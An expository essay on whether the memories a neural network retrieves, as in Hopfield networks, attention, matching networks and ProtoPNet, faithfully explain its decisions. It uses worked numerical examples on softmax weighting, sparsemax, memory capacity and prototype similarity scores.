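# Whether retrieval from stored memories explains a neural network's decisions

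## What it means to explain a decision by the memories a network retrieves

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, which training changes gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, most networks contain no record of the examples that a person could look up. Some networks also have a memory, which is a collection of stored vectors (lists of numbers). The network compares each new input with these vectors and uses the closest matches in computing its output. The idea goes back to the associative memories of the 1970s and 1980s. Some image classifiers use it today, as do language models that retrieve text from a store while generating an answer.

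People who build networks that retrieve stored memories often say that the memory makes the decisions interpretable, because one can look up which patterns the network retrieved. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks* (Wang, M'Charrak and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim for an image classifier built from Hopfield memories, which clean up or complete an input by drawing it towards stored patterns. During training, the network fills its memory with vectors computed from training images. According to the paper, retrieval makes decisions "more interpretable", and the activations of the stored patterns "directly expose the memory patterns supporting each decision". So when the network labels a picture "ship", its designers can show other ships from the training set and offer them as the reason.

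Calling the retrieved patterns "supporting" suggests that they caused the network to choose the label. That claim needs a separate argument, because seeing which patterns the memory returned doesn't establish it.

### A memory with three patterns

Suppose a network must label a picture "cat" or "dog". Its memory bank, the set of stored patterns it can read when it decides, holds two photographs of cats and one of a dog, each stored as a vector. The network's encoder turns the raw input, here the new picture, into a vector called the query. Each stored pattern has a key, and the network compares the query with each key to get a match score. Suppose the scores are 2 for the first cat, 1 for the second cat and 0 for the dog.

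A function called softmax turns the scores into retrieval weights. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

*e*² ≈ 7.389, *e*¹ ≈ 2.718, *e*⁰ = 1, total ≈ 11.107

The weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. They are all positive and add up to 1, so one can read them as shares. Each stored pattern also has a value, which is what the memory returns. In this network, the value is the photograph's label. The readout is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. "Cat" gets 0.665 + 0.245 = 0.910, "dog" gets 0.090, and the network outputs "cat".

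Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare keys to a reference book's index and values to its text. The text contains the substance but is hard to search, so readers use the index to find a subject. Keeping keys and values separate lets a designer optimise keys for search and values for content. In a Hopfield network, the same pattern serves as both key and value, so the network returns the pattern it matched. If the cat-and-dog network worked this way, its readout would be a blend of three photograph vectors instead of a vote, and a later part of the network would have to turn the blend into a label.

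The voting version is a real design. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, used it to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. In its simplest form the output is

ŷ = Σ *a*(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ

where x̂ is the new input, xᵢ and yᵢ are a stored example and its label, and *a* is the retrieval weight. They describe this as an associative memory in which the input "points" to a stored example and retrieves its label.

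### The appeal of precedents

People often explain their decisions by pointing to similar past cases. A judge cites an earlier ruling, and a radiologist compares a shadow on a scan with a tumour from last year. Classical models in psychology also treat human memory as retrieval by similarity, as Gershman and colleagues recount.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses models of this kind as part of a larger argument against training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model cannot match the first on every input, because if it did, the first would be unnecessary. So it is wrong on some inputs, and the user does not know which. Even where its predictions match, it can misdescribe how the first model reached them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal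 record. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model does not use race.

Her remedy is to constrain the model's form from the start so that people can follow its computation. She denies that this generally reduces accuracy, because finite data often admit many different models that perform about equally well, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. Case-based reasoning is one of three families she discusses, along with logical rules and point-scoring systems. Her example for images is a network that adds up similarities between parts of the picture and prototypes, which are typical parts of training images. She writes of the prototypes and their weighted similarities, "These explanations are the actual computations of the model".

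For the three-pattern network, this is correct, because the weighted sum of labels is the whole computation after the encoder. It is much less clear when retrieval is one step among many, and calling such a network "interpretable by design" can hide that retrieval explains only part of the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) responded to Rudin on this point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They wrote that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim" until somebody has verified it, and that models said to have it must be tested in the same way as explanations fitted afterwards.

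### What "interpretable" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "interpretable". Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers call models interpretable without defining the term, and that it covers several distinct ideas. For memory networks, it can mean three things. One is that the retrieval is open to inspection, so anybody with access can print the weights and the photographs. Another is that the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes the computation that produced the prediction. The third is that a person understands the explanation and could say, for instance, what the network will do with the next picture.

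A list of the memories a network retrieves does not show what the rest of the network does with them. Rudin makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which regions of an image a classifier responds to. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so they show where the network is looking but not what it does with that region. Retrieved memories can also be useful without explaining a decision, since, as Lipton points out, a diagnosis model might help a doctor by pointing to similar cases without showing how it works.

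The most important distinction here is between *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, and *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg are the usual source for it. They did not coin the terms (they trace "faithful" in this sense to 1985), but *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) still credits them with the definitional groundwork. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, worse than one that looks odd and puts the judge on guard.

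Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional system that highlights random nouns and verbs when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, even though every explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that neither human opinion nor human performance can measure faithfulness. Retrieved photographs are especially prone to this problem. Two photographs of cats shown beside a picture of a cat look like a good reason for the network's answer whatever the network computed, and an unrelated image-search program could have supplied them.

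*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the model's intermediate steps. Rudin's imaginary rule about race comes close to behavioural faithfulness but lacks explanatory faithfulness. Anyone who says that the retrieved patterns are the reason for a decision is claiming explanatory faithfulness.

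A faithful explanation may not be the only one. If the weights of the two cats are swapped, the vote for "cat" is still 0.910. Some critics of attention (the softmax weighting of words inside language-processing networks) argue that weights cannot explain a prediction if very different weights would also have produced it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the weights are meant to provide *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Both sides have a point about the swapped cats. The first cat did weigh most in the computation that took place, but the network did not need it to output "cat".

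### Taking patterns out of the memory

We can check a statement like that by intervening, which means changing or removing part of the computation and recording how the prediction changes. With three patterns, the arithmetic fits in a small table. For each row, we run softmax again on the remaining patterns.

| Patterns in the bank | Vote for "cat" | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.910 | cat |
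| Second cat and dog | 0.731 | cat |
| First cat and dog | 0.881 | cat |
| Both cats | 1.000 | cat |
| First cat only | 1.000 | cat |
| Dog only | 0.000 | dog |

A pattern is necessary for a decision if removing it changes the decision. No single pattern is necessary here, not even the one with two thirds of the weight, but the two cat patterns are necessary as a pair.

The table also distinguishes a pattern's weight from its contribution, which is how much it moves the output score. Deleting the first cat lowers the vote for "cat" by 0.179, far less than its weight of 0.665, because softmax redistributes that weight among the remaining patterns and most of it goes to the other cat. Blanking out the first cat's value while leaving the other weights unchanged would lower the vote by the full 0.665. Both interventions are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a report of a memory's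 "effect" means little unless it describes what the experimenter removed. In one version of matching networks, deleting a pattern also shifts the keys of the rest, because the encoding of each stored example depends on all the others.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned interventions of this sort into two scores for explanations that cite passages of a text. Write *m*(x) for the model's probability for its predicted class and *r* for the cited evidence:

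comprehensiveness = *m*(x) − *m*(x without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(x) − *m*(*r* alone)

A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the evidence weakens the prediction, and low on sufficiency, meaning that the evidence alone supports the prediction. The sufficiency score is nearly worthless for stored patterns in a softmax memory, because a pattern alone in the memory always gets a weight of 1, however little it resembles the input. For example, citing the first cat gives a comprehensiveness of 0.179 and a sufficiency of −0.090. Both scores look good, but citing the second cat, or any other cat photograph, would give the same sufficiency.

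Under a stricter definition, an explanation is sufficient if the facts it states, held fixed, guarantee the same prediction. The statement "the closest pattern was a cat" is sufficient in this bank, because one dog cannot outweigh a closer cat. It would not be sufficient if the bank had a second dog. With scores of 2 for the first cat, 0 for the second cat and 1.9 for each dog, the closest pattern is still a cat, but "dog" wins with a total weight of 0.61. The statement "the first cat had a weight of 0.665" is sufficient in a bank of any size, as long as the output is a plain vote, because the other weights total only 0.335.

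Necessity and sufficiency can also be matters of degree. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines them over a range of inputs. A fact's sufficiency is the share of inputs with that fact that receive the prediction, and its necessity is the share of inputs receiving the prediction that have the fact. In the original bank, the fact that the closest pattern is a cat has a sufficiency of 1. Its necessity can be lower, since two cats at 1.9 outvote a dog at 2. The paper distinguishes these proportions from causal versions, which depend on what would have happened had somebody intervened.

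### What has to hold for retrieval to explain a decision

The three-pattern network is an easy case. In a larger network, the retrieved patterns explain the output in a way a person can use only if five conditions hold.

1. The stored item is something a person can recognise. A vector computed from one photograph leads back to that photograph. A vector that averages many photographs, or that training shaped freely, may correspond to no picture anyone could look at.

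2. The network's match is a similarity that a person can grasp. The score of 2 came out of the encoder. A viewer will assume that it reflects ears and whiskers, and it may reflect the sofa.

3. The weight reflects the effect on the output. Suppose the value attached to the first cat supported both labels equally. That pattern would still have the largest weight, 0.665, and would favour neither answer. "Cat" would win by 0.577 to 0.423 on the strength of the two patterns that matched less well.

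4. Little else determines the output. Many networks have a path around the memory, a route by which the input influences the output without passing through the readout. If such a path favours "dog" strongly enough, the network outputs "dog" while the display still shows two cats on top.

5. The few items shown are enough. Nobody will look through thousands of photographs, so the display stops after a handful. Below the cut there may be hundreds of weakly matching dogs, whose small weights add up.

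Inspecting the memory establishes none of these. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in ordinary language models. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, can show that information is present there but not that the network uses it. No single test covers the whole list either. The evaluation scheme in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separately assesses whether an attribution matches causal effects, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, and whether people can understand and use it. Interventions can test the first, but the last requires user studies or expert judgement.

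The conditions also do not have to hold perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" because any explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong somewhere. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. For a memory network, that could mean accepting the retrieved photographs as the reason for a decision only on inputs where a few patterns hold nearly all the weight and the output follows the readout.

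## How retrieval weights are computed, and when they single out one pattern

In the cat-and-dog example, softmax turned three scores into three weights, and the best match got 0.665. In a real memory bank, which may hold thousands of patterns, softmax can give one pattern nearly all the weight or spread the weight so thinly that the best match gets 0.03. A picture of the best match is a fair description of what the memory returned if that pattern holds nearly all the weight, but if hundreds of patterns share the weight, it shows only one of the many patterns that were combined.

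We can predict whether the weights will single out one pattern by using the theory of associative memories. Physicists were analysing these memories decades before anyone used them in image classifiers.

### Hopfield's network

In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of *d* neurons, each of which is either firing (+1) or silent (−1). A stored pattern is a list of *d* such values, for instance the black and white pixels of a small picture. To recover the picture from a damaged copy, one sets the neurons to the copy and then updates them one at a time. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, write the update in a form that makes the role of each stored pattern visible:

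new sᵢ = sign( Σₖ mₖ xₖᵢ )

Here sᵢ is the state of neuron *i* and xₖᵢ is the value that pattern *k* has there. The overlap mₖ measures how well pattern *k* matches the current state of the whole network. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an unrelated pattern. Each pattern contributes its own value, weighted in proportion to its overlap.

These updates never raise the quantity E = −(d/2) Σₖ mₖ², which physicists call the energy. The network therefore settles in a state where no single flip would lower the energy further. When few patterns are stored, each pattern is such a state, and the updates restore a damaged copy to the pattern it came from.

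This breaks down when the network stores many patterns, because unrelated patterns overlap slightly and their contributions add up. The limit is about 0.14 patterns per neuron if one tolerates a small fraction of wrong values. A network with one neuron for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image could therefore hold about 110 pictures. Krotov and Hopfield (2016) explain in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* that above the limit, neighbouring memories merge into a low point unrelated to any of them. Stojnic (2026) points out in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* that the figure of 0.14 assumes random, independent patterns. It is therefore optimistic for real pictures.

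Even well below capacity, the network can settle into a state that was never stored. The most common of these spurious states are mixtures of an odd number of stored patterns. For example, setting each neuron to its majority value across three stored patterns produces a mixture that is also a resting state. If the patterns are random, the mixture matches each of them on about three quarters of the neurons.

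### Steeper energies

Krotov and Hopfield attribute the low capacity to the square in the energy, which makes the energy fall too slowly as the network approaches a memory. Suppose the network has 100 neurons and overlap is a plain sum, so a perfect match scores 100. An unrelated pattern typically scores about 10 or −10. Squaring these scores gives 10,000 and 100, so the right pattern outweighs a typical wrong one by 100 to 1. Raising them to the fourth power instead increases the ratio to 10,000 to 1.

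Their dense associative memories use such higher powers. With power *n*, the number of patterns a network of *d* neurons can store grows as d^(n−1). For 100 neurons and recovery without errors, their capacity formula gives about 11 patterns at *n* = 2, 360 at *n* = 3 and 7,240 at *n* = 4. To test this, they stored 2,000 random patterns in a 100-neuron network and started it from 10,000 random states. At *n* = 2 and *n* = 3, the network could not reconstruct the memories. At *n* = 4, most runs ended in perfect recovery, and from *n* = 5 upwards every run ended on a stored pattern.

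The power *n* also affects how many memories contribute to a decision. Krotov and Hopfield trained classifiers with 2,000 learned memories on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At small *n*, several memories typically contributed about equally to the answer. At *n* = 30, the top memory contributed more than any other for over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, with every other memory contributing less than 0.9 times as much. Sharper retrieval also changed what training stored in the memories. At *n* = 2 or 3, they did not look like digits, and most counted as evidence for three to five different digits. At *n* = 30, most were recognisable as whole digits or large parts of them.

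*On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) proves that replacing the power with an exponential makes the number of storable patterns grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### The continuous version and attention

Those networks handle only +1 and −1, and modern neural networks compute with continuous numbers. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, carried the exponential energy over to vectors of any values. Let the columns of a matrix X be the *N* stored patterns, let *q* be the current state, which starts out as the query, and let *M* be the length of the longest pattern. Their energy is

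E(q) = −lse(β, Xᵀq) + ½ qᵀq + (1/β) log N + ½ M²

where lse(β, z) = (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β zᵢ). The products in Xᵀq are the match scores, and lse is a smooth stand-in for the largest of them. The first term rewards a state that matches some stored pattern well, and ½ qᵀq keeps the state from growing without limit. The last two terms are constants that keep the energy from going below zero.

The update rule follows from a line of calculus. As *q* changes, the first term pulls it towards X softmax(β Xᵀq) and the second pulls it back by *q*. The two balance when they are equal, so the rule replaces the state with the right-hand side:

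new q = X softmax(β Xᵀ q)

The network scores each pattern against the state, multiplies the scores by β, turns them into weights and returns the weighted sum of the patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeating these steps always lowers the energy to that of a stationary point.

The rule is also the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Attention computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, where the rows of Q, K and V are queries, keys and values. The two formulas are identical when β is 1/√d and learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) stress in *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* that the identity holds for a single update. A transformer layer applies the update once and passes on the resulting blend, without repeating the step until the state settles. Also, the "stored patterns" in ordinary self-attention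 are the other words of the text being processed, so there is no past example to retrieve.

### One pattern or a blend

The number β is the inverse temperature. When it is near zero, all the weights are nearly equal, and as it grows the top score takes over. How large it has to be depends on how distinct the patterns are. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of pattern *i* as

Δᵢ = xᵢ·xᵢ − max over j ≠ i of xᵢ·xⱼ

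This is the score a pattern gets when the network compares it with itself, minus the score of its nearest rival.

A bank of two patterns shows how β and Δ work together. Let both have length 1, so that Δ is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Start the network exactly on the first pattern and keep updating. After each step the state is a blend with some share *p* of the first pattern, and the rule reduces to

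new p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ(2p − 1)))

If βΔ is 2 or less, the only resting point is *p* = ½, so a network that starts on one stored pattern drifts to the midpoint of the two. At βΔ = 3, it settles with a share of 0.93 on the starting pattern. That share rises to 0.98 at βΔ = 4 and 0.99995 at βΔ = 10. With β = 16, any two patterns with a cosine of 0.875 or more merge.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that retrieval settles close to the average of the whole bank if no stored pattern stands apart from the rest. If a group of similar patterns lies far from all the others, the network has a "metastable state" near the average of that group, and a query that starts nearby ends up there. A bank with a dozen similar photographs of grey cats might thus return the average of the dozen, a vector that matches none of the photographs. A display that shows only the closest photograph leaves out eleven others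 that contributed roughly as much. Such averaging is common in practice. In the transformers that Ramsauer and colleagues examined, attention in the first layers mostly averaged over everything, and in higher layers it averaged over subsets.

For well-separated patterns they prove a bound on the error. If the query and the resting point xᵢ* both lie within 1/(2βM) of pattern xᵢ, then

‖xᵢ − xᵢ*‖ ≤ 2e (N − 1) M exp(−βΔᵢ)

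The error shrinks exponentially with βΔ but grows with the number of patterns. With 2,500 patterns of length 1 and β = 16, βΔ must be about 14.1 to guarantee an error of at most 0.01, so the nearest other pattern can have a cosine of at most 0.12. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every other pattern as if it were as close as the nearest one.

A guarantee of this kind covers recovering a stored pattern from a slightly damaged copy. A new photograph is not a slightly damaged copy of anything in the bank, so the guarantee does not apply to classifying it. The photograph's best match may be only moderately good, and whether that match dominates depends on how many other patterns there are and how they score.

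### A bank of 2,500 patterns

*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic numbers. For small images, its classifier has 2,500 slots in each local memory and uses vectors of 256 numbers. The network takes the cosine similarity between the query and each slot and multiplies it by √256 = 16 before applying softmax. The paper explains that the cosine between two random directions in 256 dimensions averages 0 with a variance of 1/256. Multiplying by 16 therefore gives unrelated slots scores with a variance of about 1, which keeps the softmax from becoming "overly flat".

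It remains fairly flat. If the scores of unrelated slots follow a bell curve with variance 1, the average of exp(score) is e^½ ≈ 1.649, and 2,499 such slots add up to about 4,120. A best slot with cosine *c* therefore gets the weight

exp(16c) / (exp(16c) + 4,120)

The best slot's retrieval weight reaches one half when 16c = log 4,120 ≈ 8.32, which is a cosine c of about 0.52. At a cosine of 0.3, its weight is about 3%.

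The exponential of the weights' entropy, exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ), summarizes their spread in one number. If *k* patterns share the weight equally, it equals *k*, so it works as an effective number of patterns. For the three weights in the cat-and-dog example, it is 2.3. The figures for the larger bank follow.

| Cosine of best slot | Its weight | Effective number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 1,400 |
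| 0.4 | 13% | 870 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 140 |
| 0.52 | 50% | 78 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 8 |
| 0.7 | 95% | 1.8 |

The top row is the troubling one for anybody who wants to show people the best match. Among 2,499 unrelated slots, the luckiest usually has a cosine of about 0.22. A slot at 0.3 is thus a clear winner, with more than three times the weight of the runner-up, and a ranked display would look convincing. But 97% of the weight lies elsewhere. (Unrelated vectors partly cancel when the network averages them, so these shares do not translate directly into effects on the output.)

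In the row for 0.52, one slot holds half the weight, yet the effective number is 78 because entropy is sensitive to the long tail of tiny weights. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) uses a different effective number, the reciprocal of the sum of squared weights, which is 4 for the same row. Both measures are valid, but they would give a reader very different ideas of how complete a display of the top five patterns is.

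Park studies one relevant item among a very large number of random rivals and proves that the outcome has a sharp threshold as the dimension grows. The item takes almost all the weight if its score exceeds the logarithm of the rivals' total, and almost none if it falls short. For moderate β and independent rivals, that logarithm is log *N* plus half the variance of the scores, as worked out above. By the same formula, doubling β to 32 would lower the cosine needed for half the weight from 0.52 to 0.31. Further doubling would help much less, because raising β cannot put an item ahead of an unrelated one that happens to match better.

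### Larger banks and similar patterns

With a fixed multiplier, the weights flatten as the bank grows. In the example, every tenfold increase in the number of slots adds 0.14 to the cosine the best slot needs. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove the general result in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). If the scores stay within a range δ, then at temperature 1 no weight among *n* items can exceed e^δ/n, so all the weights shrink towards zero as items are added. They also trained a small attention network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The network concentrated its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weights became more uniform as the sets grew.

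They also measured the range of scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model, as it processed a file of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The range averaged 5.69 across the model's attention heads. A head with that range cannot give any one token more than about 7% of the weight when it attends to the whole file. Some heads had ranges up to 14.78 and could put much more weight on one token.

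Sharpness therefore has to increase with the size of the memory. In experiments with tables of cards, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) found that the best temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 cards or more, and the best temperature for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. Retrieval gave the right answer at every size tested, up to 364 cards, when the temperature was lowered as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs rose.

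All of this assumes that the rivals are unrelated to the query, but in a trained network many of them will be related, because training a classifier pushes images of the same class towards similar vectors. *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity* (2025) notes that most capacity results assume nearly ideal separation and independent features, which practical data lack. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) used artificial patterns lying near a surface with relatively few dimensions, and the stored patterns overlapped more as the number of dimensions fell.

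Suppose the 2,500-slot bank has ten classes of 250 slots each, and every other slot in the best match's class has a cosine of 0.3 with the query. Those 249 slots alone contribute about 30,000 to the total, so the best slot now needs a cosine of 0.65 to hold half the weight. Separately, a feature that all images share raises the cosine needed. If it lifts every cosine by 0.4, the differences between scores stay the same, and the best slot needs a cosine of roughly 0.9.

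The weights flatten when rivals resemble the *query*. Resemblance among the rivals alone does not have this effect. Park proves that if the number of rivals and the spread of each score stay fixed, making the scores in a group rise and fall together lowers the expected logarithm of their total. Adding copies of a rival, however, raises the total. Copies of the best match cause a subtler problem for explanation because they split its weight. In the row for a cosine of 0.7, one extra copy of the best match raises the effective number of patterns from 1.8 to about 2.7, even though a person would see the two copies as one reason.

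### Weights of exactly zero

Softmax never returns zero, because *e* raised to any power is positive. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes Hopfield memories "less interpretable", as the network gives some weight to many implausible patterns. They use a function called sparsemax instead. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

sparsemax(z)ᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0)

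with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 of the two cats and the dog, τ is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. If the second cat scored 1.5, τ would be 1.25 and the weights would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Sparsemax belongs to a family called α-entmax, which includes softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2025), in *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, bring these functions and the older Hopfield networks into one framework, in which the designer's choice of an entropy function determines how scores become weights. For α above 1 they prove that retrieval can be exact. Provided that a pattern is not itself a blend of the others, the memory returns it without any error after one update if

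q·xᵢ − q·xⱼ ≥ 1/((α − 1)β) for every other pattern j

Unlike the bound for softmax, this condition does not contain the number of patterns. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) makes the same contrast for attention. With softmax, the score lead a top item needs to keep its weight grows with the logarithm of the number of items, whereas with entmax, adding any number of items below the threshold takes no weight from those above it.

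With the multiplier of 16, sparsemax puts all the weight on one slot when its cosine is at least 1/16, or about 0.06, higher than any other slot's. In the 2,500-slot bank with unrelated rivals, the highest rival cosine is usually about 0.22. So the slot with a cosine of 0.3, which got 3% of the weight from softmax, would usually get all of it from sparsemax.

Santos and colleagues observed a similar contrast on real images. They stored the MNIST training set, used the test images as queries and counted how many patterns had a weight above zero. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so for softmax they counted weights above 0.01. At β = 0.1, softmax retrieved a single pattern for 3.5% of the queries and more than ten for 85.5%, while sparsemax retrieved a single pattern for 88.1%. At β = 1 the difference almost vanished, with 97.8% for softmax and 100% for sparsemax, so a high enough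 β can make softmax nearly as selective by this measure. However, the 0.01 cut-off can make softmax look more selective than it is. In the 2,500-slot bank, a best slot with only 3% of the weight would usually be the only one above 0.01, so the query would be counted as retrieving a single pattern.

Sparse retrieval need not make a network less accurate. Santos and colleagues also trained networks to say whether a bag of handwritten digits contained at least a given number of nines. When the threshold was one nine, accuracy was 98.4% with softmax and 97.9% with sparsemax. When it was five, accuracy was 89.0% with softmax, 91.6% with sparsemax, and 95.1% with a variant that selects sets of five patterns.

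Sparsemax helps with explanation because the patterns with positive weight form a short, complete list of what contributed to the readout. Deleting a pattern with zero weight doesn't change that readout, whereas deleting any photograph from the softmax memory in the three-pattern example changed the weights of the others. With softmax, a display of the top five patterns may leave out a meaningful part of the readout, so someone has to check how much weight the remaining patterns have.

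Even a complete list of the patterns that received weight can contain only irrelevant ones. When the input resembles nothing in the 2,500-slot bank, softmax spreads its weight over an effective number of about 1,500 slots, so anyone who looks at the weights can see that nothing matched. Sparsemax typically divides all the weight among three or four slots that scored highest by chance. The result looks as decisive as a good match, so a designer who uses sparse weights should also show the raw similarities.

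Retrieval weights that single out one pattern can still single out the wrong one. *Attention at Absolute Zero* repeated the task of finding the highest-priority item, using softmax networks trained on sets of at most 16 items. When the researchers let each trained network read only its top-scoring item, it was right on 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. The networks had learned scores with small errors that depended on an item's class. These errors were harmless in small sets, but among thousands of items the gaps between true priorities were smaller than the errors, so the networks ranked items by class instead.

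The list also covers only one read, and a network may perform many. With the settings for 32 × 32 images, the classifier by Wang and colleagues divides the image into 64 patches. Each of its six blocks reads a local memory once for each patch and a global memory once, which makes 390 reads per image. Even if every read returned exactly one stored pattern, a complete account of what the network retrieved would have 390 entries, and it would not show how much each one affected the label.

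## What is stored, and whether the network's similarity is ours

The cat-and-dog network stored photographs, so anyone could look at what it retrieved. But many memories hold vectors that no picture produced. Even when a stored vector does come from a picture, the network compares it with the input using a similarity measure shaped by training, and the result can differ from a person's judgment of how similar the two pictures are.

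### Examples, averages and learned vectors

The easiest stored pattern to show people is the encoded form of one training example. The designer runs the encoder on a training image and keeps the resulting vector, as in matching networks or the classifier by Wang and colleagues. The link between vector and image is exact only while the encoder stays the same. If training later changes the encoder, the display will pair the image with a vector it no longer produces.

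A memory can also keep a running average for each class. Whenever a picture of a cat comes up in training, the network moves the stored cat vector slightly towards the new one, for instance by the rule

new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × new vector

After many updates, no picture accounts for more than 1% of the average, and the effective number of pictures in it is about 199 by Park's measure. The average may summarize cats very well, but no photograph corresponds to it. The designer can instead show the training picture whose vector is closest, but that picture may have contributed almost nothing to the average.

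Many networks instead treat the stored patterns as adjustable values. Gradient descent changes them a little at a time, along with the rest of the network's adjustable values, in the direction that reduces errors. Nothing makes the patterns resemble an input, and in some of Krotov and Hopfield's digit classifiers they did not. One could train a decoder, another network that turns the patterns back into pictures, but *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that an earlier prototype network with a decoder failed to produce realistic images from natural photographs.

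Their own solution, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), combines learned vectors with real examples. Gradient descent first finds useful vectors, and the training program then replaces each one with the encoding of a patch from a photograph. Rudin, one of the network's designers, used it as her example for images. Most tests of whether "this looks like that" have used ProtoPNet or one of its descendants.

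### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

The usual test set contains photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet's encoder is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. It turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each vector represents a patch of the photograph. The memory holds ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is one vector of the same length.

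The network measures the squared distance between every grid vector *z* and every prototype *p*, and converts it into a similarity score:

s = log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, the scores come out as follows.

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
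| 10 | 0.10 |

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, a step called max-pooling. This score measures how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the photograph. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against one of its wing.

For each species, a linear layer then multiplies each of the 2,000 scores by a weight and adds up the products. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Unlike the patterns in a softmax memory, the prototypes do not share a fixed amount of weight, so removing one leaves the other 1,999 scores unchanged and lowers a species' total by exactly that prototype's score times its weight.

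Training has three stages, which the designer can repeat. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. The final weights stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. The training objective penalizes wrong answers, pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all of that image's patches away from the prototypes of other species.

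The projection then replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from any training photograph of its species. Finally, with the encoder and the prototypes frozen, training adjusts the final weights and drives those linking a prototype to other species towards zero. The encoder does not change after the last projection, so each prototype remains the exact encoding of a real patch.

Projection moves a trained network's prototypes, which could make its classifications worse. Chen and colleagues prove that if the moves are small enough, the correct species loses at most *m* log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) points and no other species gains more than that. Here *m* is the number of prototypes per species and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the moves. Because (1 + δ)(2 − δ) always exceeds 2, with ten prototypes per species the theorem guarantees a correct classification after projection only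 for photographs on which the correct species led by more than 13.8 points beforehand. In practice, ProtoPNet lost little accuracy. Depending on the encoder, it scored between 3.5 percentage points below and 2.9 percentage points above the same encoder without prototypes.

To show what a prototype stands for, the display program enlarges the 7 × 7 map of scores for the training photograph that the prototype came from to the size of the photograph, then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels in the top 5% of values. It also draws a box around the matching part of a new photograph. Five per cent of the pixels is about 2,500, so the box covers at least the area of a 50 × 50 square. Every map has a top 5%, so the program draws a box even when nothing in the photograph resembles the prototype.

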